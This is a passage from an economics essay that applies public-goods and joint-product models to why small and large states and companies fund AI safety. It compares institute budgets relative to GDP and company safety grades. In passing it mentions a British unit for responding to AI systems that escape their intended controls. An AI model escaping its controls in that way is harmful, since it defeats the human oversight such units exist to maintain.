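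The reversal adds little to the total. When the small actor's *c* rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the small actor contributes 0.87 more and the large actor contributes 0.48 less. More than half of the small actor's extra effort replaces what the large actor would have contributed. A large state could welcome a small state's generosity mainly because it saves the large state money.

The fraction on the right of the formula is always below 1, so the small actor never needs an advantage in *c* larger than *b*, however small the actor is. The threshold also shrinks with *b*, which matters for AI because governments devote tiny fractions of their income to AI safety. If a large state acting alone would give 0.01 percent, *b* would be about 0.0001, and the threshold for the same two incomes would be 0.00008. A little prestige or a modest industry might then be enough to reverse the pattern. Reversal would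 be much harder if governments treated AI risk as seriously as defence, because large states would then have far more to gain from acting.

The exact numbers depend on the logarithms, which make the first small amount of private benefit so valuable that every actor with a positive *c* gives something in this example. In reality, a small contribution may bring no private benefit. An institute with two employees, for instance, may learn too little to attract any business, and a state might then sensibly give nothing.

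The example separates two kinds of private benefit. If a reputation for safety raises every AI company's sales by the same percentage, a company with ten times the revenue gains ten times as much, so *c* is the same for both, which evens out the burden. A prize worth the same amount of money to everyone is larger relative to a small income. With incomes of 90 and 10, it makes *c* nine times as large for the small actor. The small actor gives the larger share once its *c* passes 0.09 and the large actor's passes 0.01.

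A seat on a committee where every country gets one could be a private benefit of this kind, as could hosting a summit. The United States already takes part in most important negotiations, so another invitation changes little for it, but the same invitation may give Singapore a voice that its economy alone would not.

### Three tests for a private benefit

Small actors might contribute to AI safety because they gain market trust, skilled staff, influence or some other benefit. Under the joint-product model, such a benefit can reverse the pattern only if it passes three tests.

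**The benefit must go only to contributors.** If one company's careful testing leads customers to trust all AI products, its competitors gain too. The company has a private reason to test its products only to the extent that customers can tell them from its competitors' products. A benefit shared within a group, such as confidential test results, meets this condition if a state has to contribute to join the group.

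**The private benefit grows with real contributions, not with announcements.** In the formula, the activity itself produces the private benefit. If a government gets all the favourable coverage on the day it announces an institute, coverage gives it no reason to fund the institute properly afterwards. Similarly, if any token payment secures a seat, a state that wants only the seat will make only the token payment. Experience of testing models is tied more closely to real contributions, because people gain it by doing the work.

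**The private benefit is worth more, relative to size, to small actors.** A benefit proportional to size can explain why a small state contributes at all, but not why it gives a larger percentage than a large state. It may still greatly narrow the gap between them.

Portugal's colonial war passes two of these tests easily. Nobody else would have held Angola for Portugal, and the stake was large for a country with the second-smallest economy in the alliance. It is much less clear that the war passes the remaining test, because Portugal's private benefit grew with the forces it sent to Africa, which were not necessarily the forces that would have done the most for NATO.

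### Choosing the mix

Portugal's case points to the model's main weakness. Cornes and Sandler treat *α* and *β* as given, so an actor that wants more of the private output must also produce more of the public one. Real governments and companies can often choose between activities that produce the two in different proportions. Those that contribute for the private benefit will prefer activities that provide more of it, even if these do little for anyone else.

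Defence ministries can choose how much of their spending benefits their allies. Sandler and Murdoch point out that strategic nuclear weapons are of no use against an insurgency or for disaster relief, so they produce mostly deterrence that the whole alliance shares. Conventional forces can serve many national purposes. An ally that cares mainly about its own interests can therefore buy infantry and leave nuclear-armed submarines to others. A table of defence spending as a percentage of GDP will show only how much that ally spent, not which forces it bought.

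Sometimes an actor can get the private output without producing any of the public one. *Impure Public Goods and Technological Interdependencies* (Rübbelke and Löschel), which applies the model to German climate policy, finds that much earlier work leaves out this possibility. A country that burns less coal gets cleaner local air and reduces global warming. But if it only wants clean air, it can fit filters to its power stations and go on emitting carbon dioxide.

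Kotchen (2003), in *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption*, added substitutes to the model, so that consumers of environmentally friendly products can also buy the private and public characteristics separately. *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (Kotchen, 2006) shows that a market for such products can then improve or harm environmental quality under reasonable conditions. It can do harm because people may buy the green product instead of making a donation that would have done more good. A company might likewise pay for a safety certificate that impresses customers and stop funding research that customers never see.

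The problem is likely to be worst for small states. Consider two ways to spend $1 million on AI safety, again with invented numbers.

| | Publishing a test method | Hosting a conference |
|---|---|---|
| Value of lower risk to the whole world | $60 million | $5 million |
| Private benefit to the state that pays | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Total gain to a state with 1% of world income | $1.1 million | $1.35 million |
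| Total gain to a state with 25% of world income | $15.5 million | $2.55 million |

Each state receives a share of the worldwide benefit equal to its share of world income, plus the private benefit. Both activities are worth their cost to both states. If each can afford only one, the large state publishes the method and the small state holds the conference. The small state then spends 25 times as large a percentage of its income as the large state does, but its spending produces only a twelfth as much safety for the world. It receives so little of the worldwide benefit that it chooses based on its private benefit. A private benefit strong enough to reverse the pattern of spending can therefore also be the reason the spending achieves little.

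The objection is much weaker where an actor cannot get the private benefit without also producing the public one. An institute, for example, cannot gain experience of testing unreleased models without looking for their faults. Outsiders can also tie the two benefits together. If a developer gave early access only to institutes that had reported useful faults, a government that wanted access would have to pay for competent testers, and holding a conference would not be enough.

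## The case that something other than private benefits is at work

Britain could do more for AI safety, relative to its size, than the United States even if the work brought it no private benefits. Its ministers might worry more about AI, its experts might cost less, or someone else might be paying for part of the work. Any of these could produce the pattern of contributions that the joint-product model predicts, but in each case something different would change those contributions.

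### Conviction

Some governments may contribute more because they care more about the risk. Buchholz and Sandler explain foreign aid this way, citing a sense of moral obligation as the reason Sweden, Denmark and Norway give a much larger share of GDP than the United States does. They give a similar explanation for Germany's climate policy, which included about €24 billion in subsidies for renewable energy in 2015.

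AI safety budgets are small enough for a few ministers and officials to decide, so one minister who takes the risk seriously may be able to give a small country a large institute for its size. A large country whose leaders have other priorities may do very little. A founder who controls a company can have the same kind of influence over it. The objection that a very small state would need a far stronger preference for lower risk to make up for its size applies only if a country behaves like one person with settled tastes.

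If conviction is the cause, contributions should change when the people in charge change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 2023 US order requiring companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, a requirement that disappeared after a change of administration. This suggests that conviction matters, but the new administration may simply have judged the cost to American industry differently. The example also concerns a large state, so it cannot show that conviction leads small states to contribute more than large ones. Among companies, shareholders may press even sincere managers to cut corners, so a founder's conviction should matter less once investors gain control.

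A government that cares only about lowering the risk should also not care who gets the credit. It would rather publish a useful test method than hold a conference that mainly brings it attention. A government seeking private benefits might well choose the conference.

### Is the satisfaction of giving a private benefit?

Conviction is harder to separate from private benefits if people enjoy contributing. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) builds a theory of giving on this enjoyment, which economists call "warm glow". *Mixed Feelings* (Konow, 2006) defines warm glow as a good feeling from giving, and pure altruism as a preference for the well-being of others. A pure altruist is just as happy if somebody else gives, while a person motivated by warm glow wants to be the one who gives.

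*Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) describes an experiment in which every dollar a subject gave to a charity replaced a dollar from the experimenter. The charity gained nothing, yet 57 percent of the subjects gave. Donors outside the laboratory also seem to want more than results. If they cared only about what a charity achieves, they would give less when the government gave it more, and with many donors these cuts would offset nearly all of the government's money. Vesterlund's *Why Do People Give?* cites a survey of earlier research in which the estimated cuts ranged from half a cent to 35 cents per dollar of government spending.

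Laboratory experiments have often found larger cuts, of 60 percent or more. One reason may be that donors outside the laboratory do not know what the government gives. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) adds that the size of the cut depends on how much others already give, so a single measurement cannot show how strong the warm glow is. All this evidence concerns individuals. Ministers and voters may enjoy their country's generosity in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

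Vesterlund counts warm glow as a private benefit because only the donor enjoys it. The category also includes prestige, relief from guilt and even what the economist Amartya Sen called "commitment", which he distinguished from sympathy. On this view, conviction is a special case of the joint-product model, because a government that acts on principle gets satisfaction from doing so.

Evren and Minardi (2011) treat warm glow as a preference instead. In their theory, people who feel warm glow value the freedom to be selfish, even when they plan to act unselfishly. Ministers with this preference would rather fund a safety institute by choice than under a treaty that required the same payment.

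The mathematics of contributions cannot settle whether the satisfaction of giving counts as a private benefit, because a larger co-benefit has the same effect on contributions as a stronger preference for the public good. But the answer determines whether the joint-product account rules anything out. If the satisfaction does count, an economist can explain any generous small state by assuming that it feels a strong warm glow, and no observation could disprove this explanation. Andreoni and Payne themselves call warm glow "something of a black box", which might contain sympathy, guilt or a wish for approval.

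The term "private benefits" is therefore more useful if it covers only gains outside the contributor's mind, such as contracts, trained staff, access to models and seats on committees. Researchers can look for these without first knowing how much an actor gave, and can observe what happens if one disappears. This definition groups warm glow with conviction rather than with private benefits.

Prestige still counts as a private benefit, because it depends on what other people can see. Vesterlund describes a law school that stopped publishing the exact size of its graduates' gifts and published only the category each gift fell into. A larger share of donors then gave exactly the minimum for a category. Inner satisfaction in giving would not explain this change.

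### Cheaper expertise

Some actors can produce more safety for the same money. Buchholz and Sandler give an example with three agents who have the same preferences and incomes of 1, 2 and 3. Each dollar from the poorest produces one unit of the public good, while a dollar from the middle one produces a third of a unit and a dollar from the richest a sixth. The poorest gives 4/9, or 44 percent of its income. The middle one gives 1/3, or 17 percent, and the richest gives nothing. (The article prints 1/6 for the middle agent, but its figures for income and private spending imply 1/3.)

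The reason is not simply that people buy more of what is cheap. With these preferences, each agent would spend half its income on the public good if it were alone, whatever its costs. Costs matter because they determine how much an agent saves when others supply the good. If *I* is its income, *S* its spillin and *r* the number of units it gets for a dollar, it contributes

½(*I* − *S*/*r*),

or nothing if this is negative. The richest agent receives 5/9 of a unit from the others. Producing that amount itself would cost 10/3, which is more than its whole income, so it has no reason to add to it. The poorest agent receives only 1/9 of a unit and could produce that for 1/9, so it keeps most of its reason to contribute.

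The shares of income are close to those in Buchholz and Sandler's example where preferences differ, in which the poorest gave 40 percent and the richest nothing, so nobody could tell from an actor's share alone whether it cares more about the good or can provide it at a lower cost. Real cases can involve both. Israel spent 5.2 percent of GDP on its armed forces in 2014 and the United States 3.5 percent. Buchholz and Sandler point out that Israel has more at stake in the Middle East and can defend itself there more efficiently than the United States, which has to send forces from far away.

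The United States probably has the advantage in AI safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American researchers without foreign co-authors do a significant majority of the work. A small state might pay lower salaries, but it would have to attract specialists from the places where most of them work.

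A small state is more likely to have an advantage in tasks that are easier for an outsider. Singapore can probably bring American and Chinese researchers together with less political difficulty than either of their governments could. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rejects the idea that a race between global powers serves any country's people. That statement might be less persuasive if one of the competitors had organised the consensus.

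If low costs explain the pattern, small contributors should get more results per dollar than large ones and should concentrate on the tasks they do cheaply. The joint-product model gives no reason to expect either.

### Tasks that need every country

The way contributions combine can also raise a small state's share. Supply may depend on the sum of all efforts, on the weakest effort alone, or on the best alone. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) calls the last two cases the weakest-link and best-shot rules.

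Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works out who contributes in each case. Each actor gains *v* if the system works and pays *c* for each unit of effort. When efforts add up, or when only the best effort counts, the actor with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* does all the work. When only the weakest effort counts, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful actor, so everyone makes the same effort, which is at most what the actor with the lowest ratio would choose.

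A small country may spend a larger share of its income on AI safety than a large one because some safety work costs the same everywhere. Suppose that every country needs the same $10 million programme to stop dangerous models from getting loose. A state with an income of $100 billion would spend 0.01 percent of it, and a state with an income of $1 trillion would spend 0.001 percent. The small state would contribute ten times as much relative to its income, even without any private benefit. This effect disappears if the task grows in proportion to the economy, as it might if the large state had ten times as many laboratories to supervise.

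People do respond to these rules. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) predicts the least free-riding when the weakest effort counts and the most when the best effort counts. The results strongly confirmed the theory when subjects acted in turn, but subjects who chose simultaneously made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

A research breakthrough resembles best effort, and the actor that has it may even give it to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. Testing is closer to a sum, since more testers find more faults, although some will find the same ones. Technical standards may belong to what Scott Barrett calls coordination, another class in the scheme that AI Impacts applied to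 AI. Examples include common standards for oil tankers and cars. Enough countries have to join, but the standards then need little enforcement because each country gains by doing what the others do.

Preventing the release of a dangerous model resembles a weakest-effort problem, since one careless country can undo the others' precautions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* raises the related concern that some kinds of incident will persist even though established technical practices could prevent them. More research would do little to prevent those incidents if the least careful developers ignored it.

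The weakest-link rule can therefore explain why a small state supervises its own developers or protects the models stored in its data centres, but not why Britain tests American models or Singapore brings researchers together. If the rule explains a small state's behaviour, the state should spend mainly on dangers that could start on its own territory. It should also do more when the least careful country improves, but not when an already careful country does.

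### Leaving the work to those who follow

In Olson and Zeckhauser's example, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis decided at the same time, and Big Atlantis bought all 12 units of defence. If Big Atlantis could decide first and never change its mind, it would do better to buy nothing. Little Atlantis would then carry the whole burden, buying 6 units. Big Atlantis would have 6 fewer units, which it values at $16.6 million, but it would save $24 million.

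In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, Varian studied the general case in which one actor contributes before another. If the actor that values the good most goes first, the total may be lower than when both decide at the same time, but it is the same if the actor that values the good least goes first.

A large actor can shift the burden this way only onto someone who values the good nearly as much. With the numbers used for Atlantis, Big Atlantis would rather pay for its own defence once it values each unit more than about 2.7 times as much as Little Atlantis does. The American economy is far more than 2.7 times the size of Singapore's, so if each country values AI safety in proportion to its income, the United States would do better to pay for the work itself than leave it to Singapore.

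People also do not always accept being left to provide a public good. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment in which total contributions were lower when subjects contributed in turn than when they contributed simultaneously, as the theory predicts. But some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than was best for themselves. First movers therefore gave more than they otherwise would have, and the first-mover advantage did not appear.

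Smaller states have some reason to expect large ones to refuse international rules on AI. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI companies when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. Smaller states that want such rules may therefore have to do the early work themselves. This explanation fits the timing of safety testing less well, because the British institute describes itself as the first of its kind, but in Varian's model a small actor that moves first contributes nothing.

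### Pressure from large members

A large state may also push small ones to pay. It would harm itself if it stopped its own safety work, but it may be able to threaten to withhold something else that a small state needs, such as advanced computer chips. If a small state funds an institute to keep its supply of chips, the chips are technically a private benefit, since only a state that pays gets them. But the benefit comes from the large state's decision, not from the institute's work. The large state could withdraw it at any time, and the small state would then lose its reason to contribute.

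Pressure works best with a clear minimum. Varian shows that when the outcome depends on the weakest effort, actors will meet a well-chosen standard of care if those who fall below it must pay for the damage they cause others. Governments that respond to pressure are therefore likely to start contributing after a demand and stay close to the minimum. AI safety has no public equivalent of NATO's target for defence spending, so there is little sign of such pressure so far, although governments may apply it in private.

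### Money from elsewhere

Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, rich countries finance a fund that helps poorer countries meet their obligations. Anyone who counted only the reductions made in each country would credit poorer countries with reductions that rich countries had partly paid for.

A small AI safety group can seem generous in the same way. If it spends $5 million on research and $4 million of that comes from a foreign foundation, the group itself contributes $1 million. Free computing power or free access to a model has a similar effect, because the company that provides it bears part of the cost.

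Tax relief also makes it harder to see who pays for AI safety. In Vesterlund's example, an American who deducts a gift at a marginal tax rate of 28 percent pays 72 cents for each dollar the charity receives. At that rate, a founder who gave $100 million to AI safety would pay $72 million. The government would lose the other $28 million in tax revenue, which would not appear in its AI safety budget. Comparisons of such budgets may therefore understate what a country with generous tax relief contributes.

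Outside money explains little about a government that funds safety work from its own taxes, as Britain does for its institute. It matters more for universities, charities and small firms. Those who receive it may also care about safety themselves. Andreoni's theory predicts that moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones will increase total contributions, so a foundation that wants more safety work has a reason to fund people who already care about it.

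### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would come from an actor that lost a private benefit while little else changed. For example, developers might stop giving a state institute early access to their models. If the government funded the institute to get that access, it would probably cut the institute's budget. A government that funded the institute out of conviction, or because its experts were cheap, would have much less reason to cut the budget if the institute could still do useful work. A steady budget would not rule out the joint-product model altogether, because the government might be getting other private benefits.

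| Explanation | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|
| Private benefits | Contributions fall when the benefit disappears, although the risk and the costs stay the same |
| Conviction | Contributions survive the loss of the benefit but change when new leaders take over |
| Cost advantage | The small actor gets more results per dollar and cuts back if its costs rise to those of others |
| Weakest effort | The actor spends on dangers that could start at home and does more when the least careful actor improves |
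| Order of moves | The small actor starts after a large one refuses and cuts back if the large one changes its mind |
| Pressure | Contributions start after a demand, stay near the minimum and fall when the threat ends |
| Outside money | Output falls when the grant ends, although the actor spends as much of its own money as before |

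## Do small actors contribute more than their share?

All of these explanations depend on some small actors giving more than their share. For states, the easiest measure to check is the budget of the AI safety institute. Relative to GDP, Britain's institute has about 60 times the budget of the American one, so the largest economy does not lead on this measure. It is much less clear that smaller states in general give more.

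### Institute budgets

Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million a year for the institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million of 2025/26. British GDP is about £3 trillion, which is 3 million times £1 million, so the institute gets

£60 million ÷ 3 million = £20 for every £1 million of GDP.

Canada set an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). If it spreads the money evenly, that is C$10 million a year. Canadian GDP is about C$3.2 trillion, so the institute gets

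C$10 million ÷ 3.2 million = C$3.1 for every C$1 million of GDP.

The ratio is the same in any currency, so £20 per £1 million is also $20 per $1 million. The table spreads the Australian and Singaporean sums evenly over their years too, and uses rounded 2025 GDP figures.

| Country | Source of the yearly figure | Budget per year | GDP | Budget per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Current yearly allocation | $10 million | $30.6 trillion | 0.33 |
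| Britain | Plan for 2026/27 | £60 million | £3.0 trillion | 20 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million | C$3.2 trillion | 3.1 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million | A$2.8 trillion | 2.7 |
| Singapore | S$50 million over five years | S$10 million | S$0.75 trillion | 13 |

The American figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a presentation by the agency that houses the centre, puts its current funding slightly higher, at $11 million. The Australian figure comes from AAP's *AI on a budget*. For Singapore, the Digital Trust Centre, which houses the country's institute, gives the size of its grant, and Aw's *Singapore to invest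 in and grow digital trust capabilities* gives the five-year period.

The table lists the countries from the largest economy to the smallest. Britain has the largest budget relative to GDP, followed by Singapore, Canada, Australia and the United States. Smaller economies tend to give a larger share of GDP, with a rank correlation between GDP and share of −0.30, compared with 0.49 for NATO in 1964. But with only five countries, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of −0.30 or lower about a third of the time. Without the United States, the correlation is +0.40. The data therefore show that one very large economy gives little relative to its GDP, and that the smaller economies among the other four don't tend to give a larger share.

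Newer funding decisions probably don't change the ranking. HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in October 2026 with no stated period. Over three years, it would raise Britain's ratio to about 33. Canada's new AI strategy includes C$50 million to expand its institute, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. If that is in addition to the first budget and covers another five years, Canada's ratio would double, but it would stay third.

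Gates and Szakal reported that the American government has asked Congress for $28 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill covered by Roll Call would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Even $28 million would be only 92 cents per million dollars of GDP. The United States would need about $82 million a year to match Australia's ratio and $610 million to match Britain's.

Averages can also hide a slow start. Australia's ratio is close to Canada's over the full four years, but it is less than half as large in the financial year AAP describes. Australia's institute has only A$3.5 million that year, or A$1.25 per A$1 million of GDP. Australian senator David Pocock asked why it would receive so little compared with its British and Canadian peers.

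### What the budgets pay for

Singapore's second place depends on a grant that predates its AI Safety Institute. The grant started in October 2022, and the government designated the Digital Trust Centre as the institute in May 2024, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The grant funds "trust technologies", which include AI safety but also, as Aw explains, ways to learn from data while protecting privacy.

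If only a fifth of the grant pays for AI safety, Singapore spends S$2 million a year on it, about the same share of GDP as Australia. If the fraction is slightly smaller, Singapore falls to fourth place and the rank correlation for the five countries becomes zero.

Singapore may also do much more than the grant covers. The government plans to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, according to Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). If 5% of S$1 billion went to responsible AI over five years, that would be S$10 million a year, as much as the whole grant. Relative to GDP, counting both amounts in full would put Singapore ahead of Britain's planned £60 million and change the correlation to −0.60. Singapore could rank anywhere from first to fourth, depending on what counts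 as AI safety.

British spending outside the institute raises the same problem. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes a new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls. This may well count as a contribution to the world, since a rogue system that starts in Britain can attack computers elsewhere. The same budget includes £24 million for the cyber security of hospitals, schools and other public services, which mostly protects Britain.

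It also has £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. At face value, the two American companies could give the laboratory more than the British government does. The credits probably cost them less than that, because running a model for one more customer usually costs less than they charge.

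When one institute gives money to another, the same money can be counted twice. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its institute would contribute C$1 million, a tenth of its average yearly budget, to the British institute's research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. That money counts toward Canada's total, so an estimate of Britain's contribution based on total spending on the British project should exclude it.

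For the United States, even $10 million may overstate the gain to other countries. ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, so foreign testers can learn less from it. Other countries still benefit if the centre persuades a developer to repair a dangerous fault before release. The requested increase from $11 million to $28 million would not all go to global safety. According to Gates and Szakal, it would pay for tests related to cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also promote the adoption of American AI and the country's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

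### States outside the table

Japan and South Korea have institutes too, but both are part of larger organisations, which makes their budgets hard to separate. Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. South Korea's is part of ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Comparable budgets for the EU, France and India are also missing.

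Judged roughly by staff numbers, Japan currently contributes less than Britain, although its economy is slightly larger. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the British institute has around 200 staff and that Japan's prime minister has indicated plans to expand the Japanese one towards that size. An earlier government draft had proposed doubling the Japanese institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. With 200 staff, Japan's institute would have about 47 people per trillion dollars of GDP, compared with 50 in Britain.

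South Korea's economy is about the size of Australia's. When its AI safety institute opened in 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported a shortage of staff for international cooperation. That may have changed in the two years since, but the Australian and early Korean cases suggest that middle-sized economies do not usually make an effort on Britain's scale.

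A more serious gap is that the table includes only governments that chose to set up an institute, so it leaves out the states that the exploitation prediction is mostly about. Olson and Zeckhauser's NATO ranking, by contrast, included even Luxembourg. Institutes have spread to more countries, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes, but most states still have none. New Zealand, Iceland and Luxembourg, for example, have no well-known institute of their own, though they may support safety work in other ways.

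A few such states are enough to reverse the result. If five countries with economies smaller than Singapore's spend nothing, adding them to the table changes the rank correlation from −0.30 to +0.77, so larger economies tend to give the larger share. Most small states in this longer list then do what Olson and Zeckhauser predicted, although the United States still gives far less than Britain relative to its size, and Singapore may still be generous.

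Counting a country without an AI safety institute as zero can be misleading, because it might contribute in other ways, such as paying for university research or sending experts to international committees. A fair test would need each country's total public spending on AI safety, even where that total is very small.

### Research and private spending

If we count research instead of budgets, the United States probably moves from last place towards the top. It has about 26 percent of world GDP, but Bucknall and colleagues found that American researchers do most of the technical work. If the United States produces even half of the research, that is almost twice its share of world GDP. To match that ratio, Britain, with 3.4 percent of world GDP, would have to produce about 6.5 percent of the research, and Singapore about 1 percent.

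The result depends on measuring size by GDP. The United States also produced most of the notable AI models of 2024, so a majority of the research may be no more than proportionate to the size of its AI industry. Dividing papers by the number of AI researchers in each country would probably also lower the American figure, because so many of those researchers work there. Researchers may also work in one country with funding from another, so paper counts are a better measure of where people do the research than of who pays for it.

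Private spending could also overturn the budget ranking. The American centre would need about $600 million more a year to match Britain's ratio. If a safety researcher costs a company $1 million a year, including computing power, American companies would close that gap by employing 600 of them. The cost per researcher is an assumption, and companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, but an industry with several large laboratories could plausibly employ 600.

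Britain would need the same adjustment. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, so its safety research could count as British because many of its staff work in Britain, or as American because Alphabet pays them. Either choice is defensible as long as the research counts only once. The choice matters much more for Britain than for the United States, because the same sum is almost eight times as large relative to British GDP.

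There is a case for leaving companies out, because the exploitation prediction for states concerns what governments decide to pay, and the American government does not decide how much Anthropic spends on safety. But the government can reasonably take that spending into account when it sets its own budget. If private laboratories already do a great deal of research, another public dollar may be worth less, and a small public budget is then partly a response to spillin from the country's own companies. A low budget for the American centre is therefore weak evidence that the United States as a whole leaves the work to others.

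### Companies

The broadest recent comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of experts graded the safety practices of nine AI companies. The table shows seven of them, and the scores for the top three are from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

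| Place | Company | Overall result | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Large AI specialist |
| 2 | OpenAI | C (2.28) | Large AI specialist |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Part of a very large conglomerate |
| 4 | Meta | Passed | Very large conglomerate |
| 7 | xAI | F | Linked to Elon Musk's other companies |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F | Small AI specialist |
| 9 | Mistral | F | Small AI specialist |

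The smallest companies did worst. Excluding xAI, whose size depends on whether one counts the companies it is linked to, and treating the other six as three pairs of roughly equal size gives a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and place, meaning that larger companies tended to do better. Among the top four alone, the correlation is −0.89, because both specialists beat both of the larger conglomerates. As with the institute budgets, whether small actors seem to contribute more than their share depends on how many of the lower-ranked ones are included.

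These grades do not measure effort relative to size. Suppose a company with 200 employees has 10 working on safety (5 percent), and a company with 5,000 employees has 150 (3 percent). The large company will probably get the better grade, because 150 people can run more tests and publish more results. DeepSeek and Mistral could therefore score badly while devoting a normal share of their resources to safety, and Anthropic's first place does not prove that its share is unusually large. A fair comparison would divide safety spending by revenue, or safety staff by total staff, but outsiders seldom have those figures.

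Small companies have less excuse for failing grades on items that cost little, such as publishing a policy on when to stop a risky project or setting up a channel for employees to report concerns. A company with 200 employees spends a larger share of its budget on such a policy than a large company does, but the sum is small for both, so a failing grade suggests a lack of interest more than a lack of money.

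The ranking also changes faster than size alone could explain. Since the previous index, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Managers' decisions are a more likely cause, although a company can lose a place because others improve.

Grades for separate areas of safety are more useful for testing the joint-product model. All nine companies passed on information sharing, with a best grade of B+. On existential safety, which concerns the danger of losing control of very powerful AI, six companies failed and the best grade was a D+, according to the Future of Life Institute. Customers and regulators can see what a company publishes, so sharing information may improve its reputation. Preparing for a disaster that would affect everyone is closer to a pure public good. The difference in grades is consistent with companies contributing more where they also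 gain something, but it could equally arise because existential safety is a much harder problem or because the panel set a higher standard for it.

Joint products also complicate any measure of spending. Suppose a company spends $100 million on making its model follow instructions reliably, and would have spent $80 million of that anyway to sell a better product. All of the work counts toward the safety the company supplies, but only the remaining $20 million counts as a sacrifice. A company can report whichever figure looks better, so two companies doing identical work may report very different safety budgets.

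Publication counts avoid the accounting problem but reflect openness as much as effort. A laboratory that finds a way to stop its model from helping with weapons may keep the details secret, either to protect its lead or because publishing them would help people get around the safeguard. Another laboratory might split one result into five papers. Dividing the number of papers by the number of staff would correct for a laboratory's size, but not for secrecy or split results. The index has a similar bias because its scores, as eWeek notes, combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, so a company that does good work in private can score badly.

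A company's contribution should also be counted separately from its home government's. The Future of Life Institute notes that Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. The three companies that failed come from the United States, China and Europe, so a company's home region is a poor predictor of whether it fails.

Nearly all these counts omit restraint. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Each could increase its safety budget in the same year it drops such a commitment, and a comparison of spending would show only the increase.

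## How the model has fared in alliances, peacekeeping and farm research

Governments have funded AI safety too briefly for economists to infer their motives from the spending. Data on defence and farm research go back decades, and economists have used them to compare the joint-product model with the pure public good model.

### Can the model be wrong?

One objection to the joint-product model is that it only redescribes what actors do, so no pattern of contributions could count against it. An economist can suppose that a small state gets a large private benefit if it contributes a lot and a small one if it contributes little.

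The objection applies to large states too. In *Free-riding in alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer (2015) point out that the United States has troops in 150 countries and about 80 percent of the world's aircraft carriers. It would spend a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark even if NATO did not exist. America's first place in the 1964 ranking may therefore reflect what it wanted for itself rather than free-riding by its allies. Private benefits can explain both the usual pattern and Portugal's departure from it.

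One reply is to measure the private benefit without looking at how much the actor spends. Another is to find a prediction of the joint-product model that the pure public good model rules out. Economists found one about how contributors respond to spillin.

### The full-income test

The test starts from a contributor's budget. An actor with income *I* contributes *q* units at a price *p* and spends the rest, *x*, on itself, so *x* + *pq* = *I*. Others supply *S* units, which makes the total *Q* = *q* + *S*. Adding the value of the spillin to both sides of the budget gives

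*x* + *pQ* = *I* + *pS*.

The right side is the actor's full income, which is its own income plus what it would have had to pay for the spillin. In the pure public good model, the actor cares only about *x* and *Q*. As long as it contributes something, its full income and the price determine both, regardless of how much of the full income is money and how much is free supply from others.

In the joint-product model, the actor also cares about its own contribution, *q*, because only that brings the private benefit. So two actors with the same full income but different spillins will usually want different totals. The table shows this for the utility function ln(*I* − *q*) + *b* ln *Q* + *c* ln *q*, with the price and *b* both set to 1. The weight on the private benefit, *c*, is 0 in the pure model and 1 in the joint-product model.

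| | More income, less spillin | Less income, more spillin |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 110 | 100 |
| Spillin | 10 | 20 |
| Full income | 120 | 120 |
| Pure model: own contribution | 50 | 40 |
| Pure model: total | 60 | 60 |
| Joint products: own contribution | 71.8 | 63.8 |
| Joint products: total | 81.8 | 83.8 |

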